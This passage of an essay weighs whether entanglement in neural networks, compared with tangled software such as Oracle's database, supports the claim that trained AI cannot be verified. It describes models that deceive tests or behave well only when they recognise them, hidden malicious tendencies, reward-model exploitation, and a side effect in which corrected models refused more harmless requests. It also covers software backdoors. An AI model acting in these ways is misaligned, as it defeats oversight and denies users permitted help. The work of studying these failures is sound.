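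The most promising candidate is that engineers can restructure a program without changing what it does, which they call refactoring. They could start on the example from 1974, in which two functions shared the variable TERMADDR, like this:

```
before:   def READT():
              return read_line(TERMADDR)

after:    def READT(addr):
              return read_line(addr)
```

If every caller passes TERMADDR to READT, the program behaves as before, but each call shows what it depends on. A programmer can then give GETDATA its own address. Foote and Yoder recommend alternating periods of growth with this kind of repair, and Goedecke describes successful rewrites that replace one small, isolated piece at a time. In another reply to oraguy, someone who says they worked on Microsoft's SQL Server for over ten years claims that its code was originally as bad as Oracle's and that the team then rewrote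 it.

### Can engineers refactor a network?

Networks allow some exact rewriting too. Engineers can reorder the units in a layer without changing any output. They can also change the directions in which a layer stores its features, if the layer sits between two steps that only multiply and add, and adjust the next weights to compensate. This could put two overlapping features at right angles, so that later training on one would disturb the other less. Like good refactoring, it would make the system easier to change without altering its behaviour.

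However, this cannot separate more features than the layer has dimensions. The five features arranged in a pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition*, for instance, would need a wider layer. In a language model, engineers would first need a reliable list of features, which nobody has. The replacement models researchers have built so far only approximate the originals.

Separating the features also conflicts with keeping the network's behaviour, because some of its answers may depend on the false signals between overlapping features. Removing those signals would change those answers, perhaps for the better. Programs can have this problem when users rely on a quirk, but a programmer can usually leave the quirk in place and restructure the code around it.

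### Five criteria and four systems

The table uses five criteria drawn from these arguments to compare seL4, an ordinary program with well-kept modules, a tangled program such as Oracle's database, and a dense large language model. The entries are judgements, and individual programs vary widely.

| Criterion | Verified kernel | Ordinary modular program | Tangled old program | Large language model |
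|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | Yes, with proofs of what the code does | Yes, mostly accurate | Yes, but often misleading | A few, such as tokens and layers; researchers label features afterwards |
| Enforceable boundaries | Strong between the programs it runs, few inside it | Types, private functions and separate processes | Few, but engineers can add them | Around adapters, but not around a behaviour learned in shared weights |
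| Traceable dependencies | Yes, under stated assumptions | Mostly, though tools miss some | With weeks of work | Yes, but they connect almost everything |
| Restructuring without change of behaviour | Yes, with new proofs | Routine, in small steps | Slow and risky, but possible | No known method that separates behaviours |
| Specification | Complete for what the code computes | Partial, with tests | Mostly the tests and the old version | Tests of some skills, but none for good conversation |

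Tangled programs and neural networks differ only in degree in how clearly their parts are named, how easily their dependencies can be traced and how fully their behavior is specified. Propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, varied widely among the programs that MacCormack and colleagues compared. A program in which every function reads and writes the same global variables is as exposed to side effects from a change as a dense network.

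Whether a system has a precise specification depends on its task, so the lack of one does not distinguish neural networks from handwritten programs. A network that adds numbers has a precise specification, but nobody can write down what a good answer from a chatbot is, even if the chatbot is written by hand.

The other two criteria show a difference in kind, but only between dense language models and tangled programs, not between all networks and all programs. Engineers can move an existing behaviour out of a tangled program into a separate process and let the processor enforce the boundary. This may take years, but each step is ordinary engineering. Nobody knows a comparable series of steps for a behaviour that a dense model has already learned. Some networks do have boundaries, around adapters and separately trained experts, but these have to be in place before the training they are meant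 to contain.

Someone who maintains a database like Oracle's could reasonably think that tangled programs and neural networks differ only in degree. If no company will ever pay to restructure the program, the possibility of restructuring it makes no difference to the next bug fix. Foote and Yoder list three ways to deal with a big ball of mud: keep it in repair, start again, or give up.

A follower of Naur might instead see a difference in kind in the first row. Even a badly named function usually exists because somebody wanted it, and an engineer can ask what it was for. A weight has its value only because that value lowered the loss, so there is no intention to recover. Code that an AI wrote and nobody read weakens this argument, unless we count what the AI was doing as an intention.

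One can also accept the two breaks but deny that they amount to a difference in kind, because both depend on what engineers currently know how to do. If somebody found a way to turn a trained model into modules that gave the same answers, both breaks would disappear, even though the original model would not have changed.

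## Does the contrast support the argument that trained systems cannot be verified?

Someone who expects better techniques to close the gap between networks and tangled programs can still accept the opacity argument, because it concerns what people can check before they build dangerous systems. Two well-known versions appeared in 2025, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Neither presents the argument as a list, but in full it runs roughly like this:

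1. An advanced AI system gets its goals from training. Nobody writes them down, and they may differ from what its developers intended.
2. Nobody can yet read a system's goals from its weights or activations.
3. Behavioural tests cannot settle the matter, because a system that deceives people might pass them.
4. When developers correct a fault, the correction may change other behaviours, and nobody can say beforehand which ones.
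5. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would do enormous harm.

So building such systems is dangerous until somebody can verify what they want. Entanglement is a reason for believing premise 4.

### Who holds which premise

Amodei's phrase for the first premise, that systems are grown more than built, comes from his colleague Chris Olah. Developers choose the conditions, as a gardener chooses the soil and the trellis, but cannot predict the structure that results. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), where he says that you can water and weed a tomato plant without any idea how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares add that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, much as any good chess program acts as if it wants to keep its queen.

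Specialists broadly agree on the second premise. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI systems. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm who had repeated the claim to the US Senate later admitted it was untrue.

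Amodei defends the third premise by comparing behavioural tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from the answers, but you would not rely on them.

His essay does not depend on the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to relying on it when they contrast AI with Deep Blue, whose engineers could predict what changing a number would do. But their case also depends mainly on the first three premises and the fifth.

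They draw different conclusions from this common ground. Amodei would bet strongly that a reliable "MRI for AI" will exist within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. He wants faster research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls to give that research more time. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has made between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the progress it needs, and propose a treaty to halt research that could lead to superintelligence. They disagree with Amodei mostly about how soon premise 2 will stop being true.

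### What an update does to earlier tests

Suppose a team draws 10,000 requests at random from those a chatbot receives and finds no harmful answers. If the true share of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003, so the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 answers in 10,000 are harmful. If the system recognises tests and behaves better in them, the sample is misleading, which is the worry in premise 3. The worry in premise 4 is that after an update, the team knows p only for a model it no longer uses.

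In a program with reliable boundaries, the earlier result would still hold for requests that never reach the changed module. In a dense network, every request passes through the changed part, so a team cannot exclude any from retesting. The team also has no specification for deciding what else to test.

In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent twenty years on formal methods, bases a case against current AI on this contrast. Boiten starts from compositionality, the principle that we can understand a system from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. The frame rule is one example. Compositionality lets engineers verify a part once and rely on it wherever they use it. Boiten argues that neural networks have no parts of this kind, so developers can test only the whole system, and their tests cover a tiny share of its possible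 inputs. The effects of retraining to fix an error are not confined to that error, so new errors are likely and hard to discover.

He also makes a good point about coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. If the tests leave half of the lines unused, engineers know where to add more. In a dense network, a single prompt uses nearly every weight, so the equivalent figure is close to 100% after one prompt and doesn't help engineers find what they haven't tested.

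Boiten overstates some of this. He writes that regression testing is "not possible", but researchers do it whenever they count negative flips, although it cannot be complete. He also writes that current systems have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their function, which is hard to reconcile with the addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku or the persona features in GPT-4o. Separately trained experts are also components, though of a limited kind. His practical conclusion is still reasonable for many uses. He would accept current AI inside larger systems that can reliably detect its errors, and he would welcome networks with compositional parts.

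### Malice in modular code

Boundaries don't make a program verifiable, because someone can hide a harmful purpose in a well-organised one. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker also makes the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself, then deletes them from the compiler's source code. The password still works, even though anyone who reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong.

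A real attack in 2024 used a different kind of concealment. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression library, and then added a backdoor. Part of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. On some versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loaded xz through another library. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Timing was not part of the library's specified interface, and nobody had found the backdoor by checking the modules.

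Defenders of the opacity argument can reply that investigators could explain both attacks once they knew where to look. David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's trick. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare this output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. The method works because the source specifies what the compiler should do. Developers could repeat a training run to show that nobody had tampered with the weights. But the training data and code do not specify the resulting system's goals, so an exact match would not show what those goals are.

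The objection succeeds against anyone who treats ordinary software as verified. Modules mostly protect against accidents, and Boiten concedes that software engineering has been less successful with security. The remaining difference between software and trained systems is the source of the hidden purpose. Someone put the xz backdoor there deliberately, whereas under premise 1, training can produce a harmful goal that nobody intended.

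### Access to every number

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to the word "opaque". They point out that developers can read every weight and activation, copy a system, run it again from the same state and alter any part of it, all at little cost. Nobody can do this to a human brain. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus makes a related point about Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between training and evolution, observing that no engineer could pause evolution, try out some clever test cases and change the process.

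Yudkowsky and Soares reply that having access to an AI's numbers is different from understanding the AI. Biochemists cannot read the position of every atom in an organ, yet they understand organs better than anyone understands the inside of an AI. They add that the numbers describe the system at the wrong level. To explain how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds, one has to describe its gears, and a complete account of its atoms would not help.

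This reply is right about reading, but it applies less to experiments. The studies that removed a persona from a Qwen model or moved attention heads' outputs between misaligned copies depended on the access that Belrose and Pope describe. Amodei mentions an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew there was a flaw to find, and researchers generally learn from an experiment only about what they thought to test.

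Belrose and Pope also argue that training works against secret plans. Gradient descent adjusts every weight, so it should dismantle the circuitry behind such a plan and reuse it for the task. Superposition gives some reason to doubt this, because it lets small networks store a rarely active feature with little interference. A disposition that matters only in unusual circumstances might therefore interfere too little with ordinary tasks for training to remove it. Nobody has measured such interference for anything as complicated as a goal.

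### Watching one shared representation

Sharing might make a network easier to inspect. If many behaviours use one representation, people can learn about all of them by watching that representation. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports a representation of this kind in several Claude models.

The researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations, h, affects the model's final activations, at the same token and later ones. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. Apart from a rescaling step, the reading is then

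word scores = U × J × h

where U is the table that the model itself uses to choose its next token. The words with the highest scores are those that the activations generally dispose the model to say, now or later, whether or not it ever says them. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials,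 or 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. Several separate computations evidently used the same direction.

This kind of sharing makes inspection easier. Only about 25 words are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The lens also worked on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model prone to writing malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that had learned to exploit the biases of its reward models.

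The main difficulty is the other 90% or more of the variation. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So a model can use information without routing it through the part that the lens reads.

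Whether this matters for safety depends on whether a harmful aim would need the workspace. Suppressing the most active workspace directions over many layers reduced accuracy on questions needing two steps of reasoning almost to zero, but hardly affected simple classification and multiple-choice tests. An elaborate plan would therefore probably need the workspace, but a harmful habit might not. The model also depended less on the workspace in mathematics when it could write down its reasoning. People can read what it writes, although *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that such text already shows signs of being unfaithful to the model's actual thinking.

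Training can also change what the lens shows. The researchers taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace. The spread of the correction was useful here, but training might also put reassuring words into the workspace without changing the underlying behaviour, and developers would need to rule that out. The researchers had some evidence against this possibility, because removing those representations largely reversed the improvement.

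### Ten corrections that worked

An engineer might also reply that corrections seem to work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it and saw its scores. They measured progress on each test as

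share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

and combined three to five tests for each failure. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for exploiting flawed goals. They also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and on larger models. That counts against any version of premise 4 on which corrections never carry over to new situations.

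Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", but the evidence for this comes from tests of mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following. The study rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop on one of these tests, and it warns that the methods may harm unmeasured abilities. In the main experiments, each run targeted one failure, so a fix for deception could have made another failure worse without affecting the score.

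Chen and colleagues addressed that problem by having agents improve ten kinds of behaviour together, in separate runs on models with 32 and 72 billion weights. They rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse, produced incoherent text, showed more awareness of being tested or refused more harmless requests. Of 340 versions of the smaller model, 116 improved on all ten, and only two failed because a behaviour had clearly got worse. Of 227 versions of the larger model, 141 improved on all ten and none failed for that reason. Developers who correct one of these behaviours therefore need not expect to break the other nine.

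A large side effect did appear elsewhere. Of the 73 rejected versions of the smaller model, 69 refused more harmless requests than before. The highest-scoring of these scored 48 on safety, compared with 22 for the best version that passed every check. The researchers caught the side effect because they had expected it and added a check for it in advance.

In another experiment, agents could see their score on only one test of resistance to hidden instructions. They closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same weakness, the model closed 2.0% of the gap on one and got worse by 11.9% on the other. A team that had only the first test would have thought the problem was largely solved.

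Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a benchmark for each failure, so it cannot correct a fault that nobody has identified. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns more generally that when AI agents do research, optimisation tends to concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues answer that in their study an objective benchmark decided whether a fix worked. This is a fair defence for failures that a benchmark can capture.

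It may not be possible to verify a trained model's goals. The check for test awareness looked for signs of it in what the model wrote. But the workspace study found that a model can represent a test as "fake" or "fictional" without saying so in its output, and that removing these representations can expose hidden malicious tendencies. Such a model could pass the check while behaving well only because it recognised the test.

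### Is entanglement necessary or sufficient?

Entanglement and unreadability are separate properties, so we can imagine systems with either one alone.

| | Separate parts | Entangled parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable way to read goals** | Read the changed part again after an update | Read the whole system again after every update |
| **No way to read goals** | Unverified, although developers can remove or replace a part | Unverified |

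Entanglement is neither necessary nor sufficient for the conclusion that trained systems cannot be verified. Suppose a network had perfectly separate modules, one of which made its plans. Engineers could retrain an arithmetic module without changing the planner, but if nobody could interpret the planner, they still wouldn't know the network's goals. Conversely, developers with a reliable and easy way to read goals could recheck even a thoroughly entangled network after each update.

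Entanglement can still make it more likely that trained systems cannot be verified, partly because it makes their goals harder to read. Amodei recalls that superposition blocked his colleagues' progress until they found that sparse autoencoders could separate some of the mixed concepts. Even then, they had found only about 30 million features in a model that may contain a billion or more. The workspace results suggest that other kinds of sharing make reading easier, so the overall effect is unclear.

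Entanglement also makes verification take longer. Suppose a thorough examination of a system takes 1,000 hours and the company updates the system 20 times a year. If each update could affect only a known 5% of the system, the first examination and the 20 later ones would take 1,000 + 20 × 50 = 2,000 hours. If every update could affect anything, they would take 1,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 21,000 hours. A company under pressure to release might do the first examination and skip most of the later ones.

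Having to repeat an examination after an update matters only if the examination is informative. If no method reveals anything about a system's goals, premises 2 and 3 already establish that nobody can verify them, and an update has no earlier result to undermine. A perfect method that took a few minutes would be easy to repeat. Entanglement therefore matters most when methods are informative but slow or incomplete.

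That is roughly the present situation, and many researchers expect it to last. Introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they combine it with other techniques. Repeated checks will eventually detect a persistent aim if the misses are random, but not if the tool cannot express that aim. The Jacobian lens has this weakness because its basic form can report only concepts that correspond to a single token.

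The evidence for premise 4 also includes no case in which a correction changed a model's goals, and not just its behaviour, without the tests revealing it. Ordinary questions were enough to reveal emergent misalignment. The harmful answers in context confusion seemed to come from a misapplied rule, with no sign of a new goal. The workspace study found tendencies that a model's awareness of testing had concealed, but it did not trace them to a correction of some other fault.

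Entanglement more directly affects what developers can do after a system fails verification. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, being able to read a system's thoughts does not make anyone able to rearrange them. If a reliable method found an unwanted goal, developers would still have to remove it without damaging the rest of the system. The attempts to edit a persona out of a fine-tuned Qwen model's weights all failed. Retraining might work better, as it did for GPT-4o, but developers would then have to examine a new set of weights.
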